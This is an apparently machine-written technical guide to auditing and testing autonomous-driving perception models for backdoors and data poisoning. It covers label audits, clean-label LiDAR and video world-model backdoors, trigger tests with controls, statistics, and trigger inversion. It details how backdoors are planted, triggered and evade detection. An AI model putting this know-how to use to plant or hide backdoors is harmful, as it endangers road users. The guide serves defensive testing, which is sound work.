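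If the reviewers find no poisoned frames in a sample of 3,000, the tester can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the data contains poisoning they would always recognise. A dataset of a million frames could still contain almost 1,000 such frames. In the lane-detection study with the two cones, Han and colleagues needed only 20 wrongly labelled images out of 3,626 to turn the predicted direction by 16 to 25 degrees, and 100 images had little more effect. This doesn't show that 20 would be enough among a million, but if they were, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one of them only about 6% of the time.

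### Objects that recur with odd labels

A single wrong label is weak evidence of tampering, because public driving datasets contain thousands of accidental ones. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) counts 17,371 missing boxes, 5,533 badly placed boxes and 829 wrong classes in KITTI's training set. The count includes areas that KITTI deliberately marks as "don't care". In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), correcting 97 KITTI images by hand raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955.

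Missing boxes are the most common accidental labelling error, so an attack that deletes pedestrians' boxes to make them disappear would be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Wrong classes are rare enough for someone to check each one. Errors in 3D boxes are harder to judge. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that some boxes in public datasets are up to 2.5 metres out of place. These errors occur because objects move while the LiDAR scans them, so a box that is two metres off is more suspicious on a parked car than on a fast one.

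Software can help find label errors, but it misses many of them. *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses vision-language models to check labels, found 39 genuine errors in KITTI test data. Penquitt (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had crowd workers recheck KITTI's pedestrians and found that 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Measured against those corrections, even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

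A tester should worry about wrong labels that repeatedly occur with the same image feature. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) shows that false labels on unaltered images are enough to plant a backdoor, and that the trigger can be a feature some of the images already contain. The wrong labels then occur mainly where that feature appears.

Suppose 18% of pedestrian labels are wrong overall, but 15 of the 20 pedestrians next to a fallen cone are mislabeled. The expected number is 3.6, and the chance of 15 or more is about 4 in 100 million. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to compare many kinds of object, and some will have high error rates by chance. Even after a thousand comparisons, the chance of at least one result this extreme is only about 1 in 24,000. These figures assume that the 20 cases are independent. Twenty frames of the same pedestrian count as one case, and one careless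 annotator could have made all 15 errors.

Another way to find odd labels is to compare each example with others that look similar. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) does this for an attack that flips 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 but does not change the images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. For each image, the program finds the 20 others with the most similar features and calculates what share of them have a different label. A higher share makes the image's label more suspicious.

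The result depended mostly on which network supplied the features. Dey and Islam measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For dogs labelled as cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from the model trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without those labels. The poisoned model had learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats, so its features placed them among the cats.

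A good AUROC did not guarantee a safe model, though. On two of the four pairs of classes, a rival method had the higher AUROC but left more than twice the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining. Dey and Islam's preferred audit removed the attack on one pair and left about a quarter of it on the other three. A tester should therefore delete the suspicious examples, retrain, and measure the remaining ASR. That measurement requires a trigger to test with. Without one, the list of suspicious labels is still a good place for reviewers to start.

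In driving data, the same comparison would work on image crops of labelled objects. It can't find a pedestrian whose box someone deleted, because there is no label to compare. To find deleted boxes, the tester can run an independently trained detector over the training images and list its high-confidence detections where the dataset has no box.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still carries a correct label. For *MIRAGE*, a LiDAR backdoor published in June 2026, Parsons and Li poisoned only 16 frames, about 0.5% of the training set, by adding a ball of extra LiDAR points to one car in each. A random sample of 560 frames would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned frame, but a reviewer checking its labels would approve it because the object labeled "car" is a car. Reviewing the labels of all 3,260 frames would not reveal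 the poisoning either.

Reviewers asked to look for strange objects as well as wrong labels might still notice the ball, which is roughly two metres across and has about 1,000 points. A physical version could be smaller and less obvious, but Parsons and Li have not built one, and all their results come from edited point clouds.

They tested the poisoned detector on 200 frames in which a pedestrian or cyclist carried the ball. It reported 73% of these people as cars and missed another 26% without reporting a car. When they used a ball of random points in both training and testing, the figures were 42% and 58%, so the detector recognized almost no one as a person in either case.

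Parsons and Li don't report how an unpoisoned detector performs on the same frames. A dense ball of that size could well hide a pedestrian from any detector, and the total share of lost people varied much less with the poisoning rate than the share reported as cars. The 99% total is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. The extra misclassifications are better evidence, at least for this detector. On a second detector, with 10% of the frames poisoned and a looser definition of success, the random ball caused more misclassifications (57% against 48%), although most of them had low confidence.

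Parsons and Li tested no defences. They argue from earlier work that existing ones would struggle, partly because researchers developed most of them for classifiers, which give one answer per input. They consider searching for small, very bright clusters of points on cars, but expect too many false alarms because reflective traffic signs look similar in LiDAR data. They may be right, but signs are seldom attached to cars, and nobody has measured how many false alarms number plates and reflectors would cause.

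Camera data have the same problem. In *Attacking by Aligning* (2023), the attacker alters only the images, not the annotation files, and the resulting detector misses objects or reports ones that don't exist. Han and colleagues also tried a version of their lane attack in which the labels matched the full-size images. The trigger and a different road appeared only when the training software shrank the images. The resulting detectors were off by 21 to 35 degrees on triggered images. Reviewers should therefore check the resized images that the model receives, which labelling firms normally don't see.

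Abbasi and colleagues accordingly recommend label audits for wrongly labelled poisoning and other methods for the clean-label kind, among them checks of a model's internal features. (Two well-known checks of internal features, activation clustering and spectral signatures, are better suited to wrongly labelled poisoning.)

Once someone has confirmed a few poisoned examples, finding the rest becomes easier. Han, Atefi and colleagues compare every training image with a small set of images that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, against clean-label attacks that work without a trigger, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. It also weakened clean-label backdoors. Finding the first few examples is hard for a tester because annotators rarely recognise poisoned images.

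Mistakes in the verified set can severely weaken detection. When Zeng and colleagues put one poisoned image into a supposedly clean set of 100, the share of poisoned images that one detection method caught fell from 99.95% to 3%. They tested a different method, which relied only on clean examples, but any reference set should still come from recordings that the company made and labelled itself.

### What augmentation does to poisoned data

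Developers often enlarge a dataset by augmentation, adding altered copies or newly generated examples. Some earlier studies suggested that augmentation cleans the data, because generated examples resemble the common, harmless ones. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in one experiment in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*.

They trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of object, using 3,000 shapes from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed 3D objects. To poison a shape, they deleted a random half of its points and kept its label. In the augmented version, they trained a generator on one class, in which some shapes were poisoned, and then trained the classifier on the generator's output. With 40% of that class poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 5.8% without augmentation and 17.6% with it. With 20% poisoned,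 the ASR was 2.8% without augmentation and 12% with it.

Lazrag and colleagues define ASR here as the increase in missed objects divided by all 600 test shapes, only 300 of which belong to the attacked class. An ASR of 17.6% therefore means about 106 extra misses among the 300 objects in that class, or 35%, compared with about 12% without augmentation.

The experiment used no trigger. It shows that a generator can pass on damaged shapes and make a classifier less accurate, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. It is still unknown whether a backdoor would survive the same process. ModelNet shapes are also much simpler than LiDAR recordings of a street, and 40% is a very high poisoning rate.

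The result is still a good reason not to treat augmentation as a defence. Simpler methods, such as pasting labelled cars from one scene into others, can spread poisoning too. If a program pastes each of 16 poisoned cars into ten new scenes, the training set has 176 poisoned frames instead of 16. Testers should audit the data both before and after augmentation, and record which original each new example came from. For examples made by a generator, they can only record the generator's whole training set as the source.

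### Training comparison models on separate sources

A company that buys recordings from five suppliers can train six detectors of the same design, one on all the recordings and five that each leave out a different supplier. It then runs each of those five on the recordings left out of its training. If supplier C deleted the bounding boxes around pedestrians next to fallen cones, the detector trained without C's recordings will probably find these pedestrians and contradict C's labels.

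*META-SIFT* uses the same principle. A model trained on the clean part of a dataset makes large errors on the poisoned part, so Zeng and colleagues search for the split that makes these errors largest. The method selected subsets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks on image classifiers. Nobody has shown that it works as well on driving scenes, where one frame can contain a poisoned object and twenty clean ones.

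Most disagreements between the detectors will have benign causes, such as different cities, cameras or weather. If C supplied labels for 100,000 objects and a detector disagrees with 2% of them, the tester has 2,000 cases to explain. Grouping these cases by nearby objects, such as the fallen cone, is more practical than reviewing them one by one.

Comparison models are much less useful for finding clean-label poisoning. The poisoned *MIRAGE* frames show cars labelled as cars, and a detector trained without those frames would probably label them as cars too. The models' outputs differ when a pedestrian carries the ball, which no training frame shows. But once a tester has a suspected trigger, the comparison models make good baselines. If only the detector trained without supplier C still detects the pedestrian, the backdoor probably came from C.

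The comparison also fails if the sources aren't independent. Five suppliers may use the same labelling firm or include the same public dataset, and all six detectors may start from the same pretrained backbone.

### Backbones, outsourced training and the weight file

Developers often download a backbone, the part of a model that turns an image into features, that somebody else has trained. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI* that every system built on such a shared image encoder inherits its weaknesses. A driving company cannot detect a backdoor in a downloaded backbone by auditing its own recordings, even if it checks all of them.

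Auditing the backbone's training data is rarely realistic. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets and pretrained models it uses, but they still recommend sourcing data carefully and checking a model's provenance. Their report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, summarises TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

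Comparing the backbone's hash with the publisher's will reveal a swapped or damaged download. To look for a backdoor in the publisher's own version, the tester can train a second detector on the same driving data, using another publisher's backbone, and compare the two detectors on triggered inputs. This helps only if the two publishers didn't train on the same poisoned images. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor; Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

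If a contractor trains the model, the company should ask for the data, code and settings and repeat the training itself. Two runs with the same data, code and settings usually give slightly different weights, so a mismatch alone isn't evidence of tampering. The company can compare how the two models behave, or use the one it trained. Using its own model avoids any backdoor that came from undisclosed data or the contractor's machines, but not one in the delivered data or code.

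Even a perfect audit of the training data won't find a backdoor that an attacker planted by altering the model's weights directly, as Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues did in *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026). A hash recorded at the end of training and checked again before the model goes into a car will reveal changes made in between. If a model arrives without such a record, the tester has to look for a backdoor in the model itself, by inspecting its weights or running triggered inputs through it.

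## Building and running tests for known triggers

Testing for a known trigger involves placing it in front of the sensors and checking whether the model fails. Each test case needs three versions of the same scene: one clean, one with the trigger, and one with a control object of about the same size in the same position. The control is needed because detectors without a backdoor also miss some pedestrians who carry umbrellas or stand behind traffic cones. The main measure is the failure rate with the trigger minus the failure rate with the control.

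### Three versions of each scene

Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, studied a backdoor that hides people from a detector when they are near a particular blue T-shirt (about $3.50 online). They also tested shirts of the same style in other colours, which the closest earlier study had not done. These shirts are good controls because they cover the same part of the body and crease in the same way, so if the detector misses only the people in blue, the shape of the shirt can't be the reason.

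For each case, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the intended failure as a rule that a program can check, such as "no pedestrian box overlaps the true box by at least half".
2. Choose a control that matches the trigger in size, position and contrast but lacks one property that the attacker probably relies on, such as its colour or material.
3. Record or edit the three versions and change nothing else. Outdoors, vary the order, because the light changes during the day.
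4. Run all three through the same version of the model, and through an independently trained reference model.
5. Count the intended failure separately from all other errors.

A control can be too similar to the trigger. In one of the *CIS-BA* videos, where the trigger is an umbrella held overhead, the false activations occurred when the umbrella was almost in the trigger position. An umbrella held slightly to one side would therefore set off that backdoor some of the time, and subtracting the control result would understate the backdoor's effect. An umbrella held far to one side avoids this, but it no longer covers the head. It's worth using both controls and reporting their results separately.

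Suppose a tester runs 60 scenes and gets these results:

| | Fails with control | Works with control |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with trigger | 4 | 14 |
| Works with trigger | 2 | 40 |

The failure rate is 30% with the trigger (18 of 60) and 10% with the control (6 of 60), a difference of 20 percentage points. Only the 16 scenes in which the two results differ provide evidence about the trigger's effect. If it had no effect, the model would be equally likely to fail with the trigger or with the control in each of these scenes, and the chance of it failing with the trigger in 14 or more would be 137 in 65,536, or about 0.2%.

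A tester who checks ten triggers this way at the usual 5% significance level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10). The simplest remedy is to repeat the test in new scenes.

The clean version, which isn't part of the subtraction, shows how much harm the control does by itself and whether the scene is usable. If the detector already misses the pedestrian in the clean version, adding an object can't show much.

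### Counting objects, frames and encounters

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian with the trigger 20 times. Each approach lasts 100 frames, and four parked cars are also in view. In five approaches the detector loses the pedestrian for 40 frames in a row, and it makes no other errors. The failure rate is then

- 2% per object (200 of 10,000 sightings),
- 10% per frame (200 of 2,000), and
- 25% per encounter (5 of 20).

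The tester should report all three rates, each with its own control rate. The rate per object, broken down by class, shows which classes the trigger affects. The rate per frame is the one to compare with most published results. The rate per encounter most closely reflects the danger. If the same 200 misses occurred one at a time, spread over all 20 approaches, the first two rates would not change, but the car would probably brake every time.

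Testers also need to separate the intended failure from other errors, because a single score can make an attack look much stronger than it is. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) re-examined an older attack that gives triggered objects a false label. On MS-COCO images, FCOS, a common detector, gave the false label to 99% of the triggered objects, but for 76% of them it also reported the correct label in another box. They call this second figure the true detection rate. Their own attack, in which the attacker also controls the training process, had about the same attack success rate (ASR) but a true detection rate of only 3%.

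A planner that receives both "stop sign" and "pedestrian" for the same spot may still brake for the pedestrian, so the two attacks are not equally dangerous.

Mean average precision (mAP) is similarly misleading for disappearance attacks. In the same study, another older attack made only 29% of the triggered objects disappear, yet it reduced FCOS's mAP on triggered images to 4.9 out of 100. Dunnett and colleagues found that duplicate and phantom boxes often caused such low scores. For each triggered object, the tester should therefore record whether the output contains the correct label, the false label, both or neither, and count phantom objects separately.

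Dunnett and colleagues made a separate test image for each object, with the trigger on that object alone, so it is clear which trigger caused which error.

### Position, size and viewing angle

A test can miss a backdoor if it puts the trigger in the wrong part of the image. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested two backdoors by editing triggers into MS-COCO photographs at 144 positions on a regular grid. The first backdoor was trained with its trigger always in the top-left corner. It had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94% in that corner, averaged over six attack goals, but only 21% averaged over all positions. The second used photographs of a mug from many viewing angles as its trigger. Its ASR was 94% in the corner and 91% over all positions, even though the viewing angle varied at random.

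Angle and position changed together in the mug test, so the result doesn't separate their effects, but it does show that an attacker can make a backdoor fairly insensitive to either. The test used only mugs edited into photographs, so it is still unknown how well the backdoor would work with a real mug on a street.

The first backdoor is harder to find. When its goal was to relabel every object as a person, the attack success rate was 85% in the corner and 4.5% on average. If such a backdoor works in only one twentieth of the image, testing the trigger at six random positions has about a 26% chance of including one that works (1 − 0.95^6). Recording the car's whole approach helps, because a roadside object moves from near the centre of the image towards the edge as the car gets closer.

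Distance matters mainly because it changes the size of the trigger in the image. In another of their experiments, a trigger that was 50 pixels wide in training had an ASR of 87% at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels, and below 10% at 10 pixels. An object 50 pixels wide at 10 metres is 10 pixels wide at 50 metres, so a test at 50 metres alone could easily miss this backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the clean-label attack from *Attacking by Aligning*. The attack's ASR on the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 62% to 38% when they scaled the trigger to fit each object.

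Real triggers show the same pattern. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) had already warned in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that attacks weaken when the trigger's location or appearance differs from training. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes tests with a physical trigger filmed at angles from 15 to 165 degrees and distances from 1 to 5 metres. The success of fixed patterns dropped significantly as angle and distance changed. Ma and colleagues varied lighting, distance, angle, crowding and movement in their 19 videos of T-shirts and other everyday triggers, and found that distance and lighting mattered most. A tester with a limited budget should probably test those two first.

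### Covering pairs of conditions

Ten triggers, six positions, four distances, three light levels and three kinds of weather make

10 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 combinations.

With edited images, the tester can run all 2,160 combinations. Three versions of each combination in 20 scenes make 129,600 images, which a detector can process in about 43 minutes at 50 images a second. With real objects, 2,160 combinations are far too many to test.

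The usual solution is a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of any t conditions at least once. For pairs, t is 2. There are 10 × 6 = 60 pairs of trigger and position, and each test can contain only one of them, so the list needs at least 60 tests. Sixty are also enough. If i is the number of the trigger (0 to 9) and j the number of the position (0 to 5), the tester runs every pair of i and j once and chooses

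- distance number (i + j) mod 4,
- light level number (i + j) mod 3, and
- weather number (i + 2j) mod 3,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Every distance then occurs with every kind of weather, every trigger with every light level, and so on. With clean and control versions, this takes 180 recordings.

The case for testing pairs of values comes from ordinary software bugs. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that in a web server, about 40% of failures depended on a single value, another 30% on two values, and almost 90% on three or fewer. They had not yet seen a failure that needed seven values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six values.

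These statistics are about accidents, but an attacker can choose how many conditions a backdoor needs, and has a good reason to choose more than two. Suppose the backdoor works only with one trigger, in one position, at night. The 60 tests include only 60 of the 180 combinations of trigger, position and light level, so the chance of including the right one is one in three. If the third condition is distance instead of light, the chance is one in four. Covering every combination of three conditions would take at least 240 tests.

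A covering array also can't include a condition that the tester didn't think of. The red-car backdoor needs only a pair of conditions, the mark and the colour, but the design above has no factor for the colour of cars. *FIGhost* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by fluorescent ink on a traffic sign, which lets the attacker control when it takes effect. The ink glows under ultraviolet light, which three light levels such as day, dusk and night don't cover. Random tests vary conditions that nobody listed, and *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), which applied covering arrays to driving perception, notes that testers typically use covering arrays alongside random tests.

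### No failures in 300 trials

The limit for the 60 umbrella pairs came from a general formula. After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. With 300 trials the limit is about 1%. It applies only to the trigger that the tester used, and only to the mixture of conditions in the trials.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit | Example |
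|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | One trigger in the 60-test design |
| 30 | 9.5% | One of ten triggers that share 300 trials |
| 100 | 3.0% | The night-time third of 300 trials |
| 300 | 1.0% | One trigger, all conditions together |

The 60-test design is good for finding strong backdoors that work in many conditions, but passing it proves little about any single trigger. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the tester would need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure.

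The formula requires independent trials, so counting each frame as a trial can be misleading. The 17,100 frames in *CIS-BA* come from nine videos, and the roughly 11,800 test frames of Ma and colleagues come from 19. If a model passed all 11,800 frames, treating them as independent would give a limit of 0.03%, while counting each video as one trial would give 15%.

The effective number of trials is usually somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate it as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per drive, and ρ measures how similar frames from the same drive are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 300 frames from ten drives with ρ = 0.5, this gives about 19 effective trials and a limit of 14%. However, a test with no failures provides no data to estimate ρ for failures. It is safer to count each encounter once, as in the umbrella test,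 and to change the street, the person and the time of day between encounters.

### Edited images and real objects

| Type of test | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edited recordings | Thousands of exactly matched scenes | Shadows, reflections and LiDAR returns may be wrong |
| Simulation | Whole encounters in which the car brakes and steers | Simulated sensor data differ from real data |
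| Recordings of printed or real objects | Real light, materials and sensors | Few scenes, and the car doesn't react |
| Track test | The complete car | Very few runs, usually on one empty road |

Dunnett and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of the first and third types. They trained backdoored detectors on street photographs with a blue square edited onto a traffic sign as the trigger. They then tested the detectors on similar edited photographs and on a public set of photographs of physical signs with a physical trigger. The table shows the results for their own attack, with the trigger in fixed positions on the sign. One set of models was meant to miss the signs and the other to mislabel them.

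| Detector | Signs missed: edited → real | False label: edited → real | Correct label still reported: edited → real |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% → 60% | 96% → 85% | 7% → 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% → 62% | 98% → 90% | 4% → 27% |
| DINO | 98% → 85% | 96% → 82% | 2% → 19% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 8% → 31% |

The attack was clearly weaker on real signs, but still strong. The last column shows the largest change. On real signs, the mislabelling models often reported the correct label as well, which the ASR alone does not measure.

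The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways. However, a Faster R-CNN model on which an older disappearance attack hardly worked serves as an accidental control. It missed only 0.5% of the real signs with the blue square, so the square itself doesn't hide signs from this type of detector, and almost all of the 62% must be due to the backdoor.

Triggers don't always get weaker in the real world. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack in which a trigger makes a detector label a real give-way sign as a 110 km/h sign. When Dunnett and colleagues tried this attack on DINO, it produced the false label on 22% of the edited signs and 42% of the real ones. For a thermal camera, *Physical Backdoor* (Yin, 2024) reports a peak attack success rate of 98.2% on digital data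 and 98.4% at a real intersection and car park.

Digital triggers are probably least reliable for LiDAR. Chaturvedi and colleagues, who built the reflective "Baby on Board" plate, point out that such triggers often fail in practice because they don't account for how materials reflect laser pulses. The tester should therefore start recording real objects early for a LiDAR trigger.

It makes sense to start with edited images, which can cover the whole grid, and use the results to choose which positions and distances to try with real objects. A trigger that fails in edited images still needs at least a small physical test. Otherwise a tester could dismiss an attack like the one on DINO, which was about twice as strong on real signs.

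### Following an error through the car

A missed detection doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. A tracker usually runs between the detector and the planner. It links detections from frame to frame and keeps an object on its list for a short time after the detector loses it.

Suppose the tracker keeps lost objects for half a second, and a car at 50 km/h is 40 metres from a pedestrian and has not begun to brake. If the detector loses the pedestrian for 0.4 seconds, the planner's input hardly changes. If the gap lasts two seconds, the tracker drops the pedestrian after half a second, and the pedestrian reappears in the planner's input when the car is 12 metres away. If the car then takes another half second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. The tester should therefore save the outputs of the detector, the tracker and the planner with timestamps from a common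 clock, and compare all three between the trigger and control versions.

Recorded data allow only open-loop tests, in which the car's decisions don't affect the recording. Closed-loop tests require a simulator or a real car, because the car's braking and steering change what its sensors pick up next. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes both kinds of test for an attack on cars that share sensor data with each other. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, one version of the attack made the car brake without cause on 9 of 12 roads. Another version altered the car's perception output to place a stopped vehicle outside the car's lane, and delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before the collision.

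The perception error from this attack affected driving in both versions, though far from every time. The samples are small and the attack is not a backdoor, but a backdoor that shifts bounding boxes would cause the same kind of error.

Open-loop scores can even rank systems wrongly. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares several ways of retraining driving models on dangerous scenes. For one model, DiffusionDrive, the training data that gave the lowest collision rate in an open-loop test slightly raised the closed-loop rate, from 37.5% before retraining to 38.8%. Another set of training data did worse in the open-loop test but cut the closed-loop rate to 19.2%.

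Closed-loop failure rates are usually lower than open-loop ones because the car can still brake or swerve, as *KG-ASG* (2026) explains. It recommends comparing each planner only with its own closed-loop baseline in the same scenes. The baseline matters because one driving model in *ReasonBreak* (2026) often left the road without any attack, and an attack on an already unstable path could hide one failure while causing another. In the simulator, too, the tester should run clean, trigger and control versions from the same starting point.

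Track tests are the closest to real driving, but they are slow. Testing a single trigger on 300 scenes, each in three versions, requires 900 approaches, which take 75 hours at five minutes each. Track tests are therefore more useful for confirming a few suspicious cases, with a soft dummy in place of the pedestrian, than for showing that a failure is rare.

### The yellow delivery rider

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, June 2026) illustrates both how a backdoor in perception can affect driving and the use of look-alikes. It attacks a video world model, a network that predicts the next frames of the car's camera video. A second network plans the car's path from the world model's internal representation. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, edited into four consecutive frames from nuScenes. When the rider appears, the backdoored model predicts an empty road.

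| Model | Object in the scene | Missing from the predicted scene | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With backdoor | Yellow rider (trigger) | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| With backdoor | Rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| With backdoor | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |
| Without backdoor | Yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

The two look-alikes each share one feature with the trigger. The combined failure rate in the last column is 62 points lower for the blue rider and 55 points lower for the yellow bicycle than for the trigger, so the model responds mainly to the combination of features rather than being bad at predicting riders or yellow objects in general.

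But 24.6% and 31.4% are still about 2 and 2.5 times the rate for the yellow rider in the model without the backdoor. The look-alikes may partly activate the backdoor, or they may just be hard to predict. Telling these apart would require showing the look-alikes to the model without the backdoor, and Shuai and colleagues don't report such a test. The sample may also be too small to show that the difference is real. Their appendix lists only 28 triggered validation windows for this model, although 92.5% of 28 is not a whole number. With 28 cases, a gap of 55 points is far too large to be chance, but the gaps of 12 and 19 points between the look-alikes and the model without the backdoor could be.

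If the look-alikes do partly activate the backdoor, a tester who guesses the trigger slightly wrong and uses a blue rider might still see about 15 failures in 60 scenes instead of the normal 7 or 8, which is enough to justify a closer look. The measured effect would also depend on the choice of control. The backdoor adds 55 points with the yellow bicycle as the control and 74 points in the comparison with the other model, so it is better to report both.

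The planning network was trained only on correct paths, so its unsafe paths probably come from the corrupted predictions. The best evidence for this is from the model without the backdoor, where the two failures coincided in 12.5% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance. The 86.2% overlap in the backdoored model is weaker evidence, because failures with rates of 92.5% and 90.3% would coincide in about 84% of cases even if they were unrelated.

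How long the trigger stays in view also matters. When Shuai and colleagues included sequences where the rider appeared in only some of the four frames, the combined rate fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. A test for this kind of backdoor should therefore use whole sequences and keep the trigger visible throughout.

All these tests were open-loop. The unsafe paths are plans to continue forward where the car should have yielded, and Shuai and colleagues did not measure collisions. In closed loop, the model would receive new frames as the rider came closer. The car might then brake in time, or the model might keep leaving the rider out of its predictions until the crash.

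## Searching for unknown triggers by reconstructing them

Tests for known triggers require the tester to have a possible trigger in mind, such as a yellow delivery rider. A tester who has the model's weights can instead use a program to search for the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. The program adds a small pattern to clean images and adjusts it until the model fails on nearly all of them. The method was developed for image classifiers. On object detectors, it has done very well in some tests and failed completely in others.

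### Neural Cleanse

Most trigger inversion methods build on Neural Cleanse, from 2019. It needs white-box access and a small set of clean images, but no triggered ones. For each class, the program searches for a pattern p, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image. Where it is 0, the image stays as it was, and values in between mix the two. The program looks for the m and p that minimise

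average over clean images x of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·Σm,

where f is the model and t the target class. The loss L is large when the model gives t a low probability, so the first term rewards patterns that turn every image into t. The second term adds up the mask and penalises large patterns, and λ sets the balance between the two. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, describe how the search proceeds:

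1. Choose a target class and start with a small λ, so that the pattern first becomes effective at any size.
2. Blend the pattern into the clean images, run the model, and use the gradient of the loss to adjust m and p slightly. Repeat this many times.
3. Raise λ step by step, which shrinks the mask while the pattern still works.
4. Do the same for every other class and compare the final mask sizes.

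The program will find some pattern for every class, even in a model without a backdoor. For example, pasting a cat onto any photograph will probably make a classifier output "cat", but the cat has to be fairly large. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to one class, so the mask for that class should be much smaller than the others.

### The outlier test

Suppose a classifier has six classes and the final masks cover 92, 88, 95, 90, 85 and 21 pixels. The median is 89. The distances from it are 3, 1, 6, 1, 4 and 68, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 5.2. The outlier score of the last class is therefore

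(89 − 21) / 5.2 ≈ 13,

against a usual threshold of 2. Using medians makes a big difference here. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same class would score only about 2, because the small mask itself inflates the standard deviation.

The threshold of 2 is fairly loose, though. If the mask sizes were 90, 89, 90, 88, 89 and 85, the last class would score 2.7, although its mask is hardly smaller than the rest. False alarms also become more likely with more classes. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a bell curve, the chance that at least one unusually small mask would score above 2 is about 21% with ten classes and 84% with eighty. A score of 13 is hard to explain by chance, but 2.5 is only a reason to look at the pattern.

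### Why detectors are harder

Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on every image. A backdoor in a driving model may affect only pedestrians, so the program has to search separately for each pair of victim class and target class. With the 80 classes of MS-COCO, that makes 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs. Attacks that make objects disappear also need a target class, and the usual solution is to treat "background" as one more class. A pedestrian disappears when the model classifies the pedestrian's boxes as "background", and a phantom car appears when the model classifies a background box as "car".

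The program also has to choose where to put the pattern and which boxes to change. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an image of 300 by 300 pixels has about two billion possible boxes. If the trigger and a shifted box can each take any of these positions and sizes, there are roughly 3 × 10²⁰ combinations for 80 target classes.

Non-maximum suppression also complicates the search because it keeps or discards whole boxes. A slight change to the pattern usually has no effect on the final list, so the program gets no gradient to follow. The search therefore has to use the raw predictions. SSD, an older detector common in these studies, produces 8,732 of them per image, and about eight remain in the final list on MS-COCO.

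*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem with averaging the loss over all boxes near the victim object. In one backdoored model, 84 boxes surrounded the object, and the real trigger changed only about ten of them. Suppose the target class has a confidence of one in ten billion in each of the 84 boxes, so each box has a loss of −ln(10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 23. A pattern that completely flips the ten vulnerable boxes lowers the average only from 23 to about 20, which is a very weak signal that the search is getting close.

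For backdoors that make objects disappear, the average loss misleads in the opposite direction. In another model, 85% of the boxes near the object already had high "background" confidence before anyone added the trigger. In one search, the average loss fell below 0.1 although the pattern had hidden no objects.

### How Django weights the boxes

Django solves this by giving boxes different weights. A box's weight follows a bell curve over its confidence in the target class. The curve is initially centred on 0.1, the confidence at which Django counts a box as flipped. As the search goes on, Django moves the centre and narrows the curve, so boxes that hardly react to the pattern and boxes that have already flipped count for little. Boxes that overlap more with the real object count for more.

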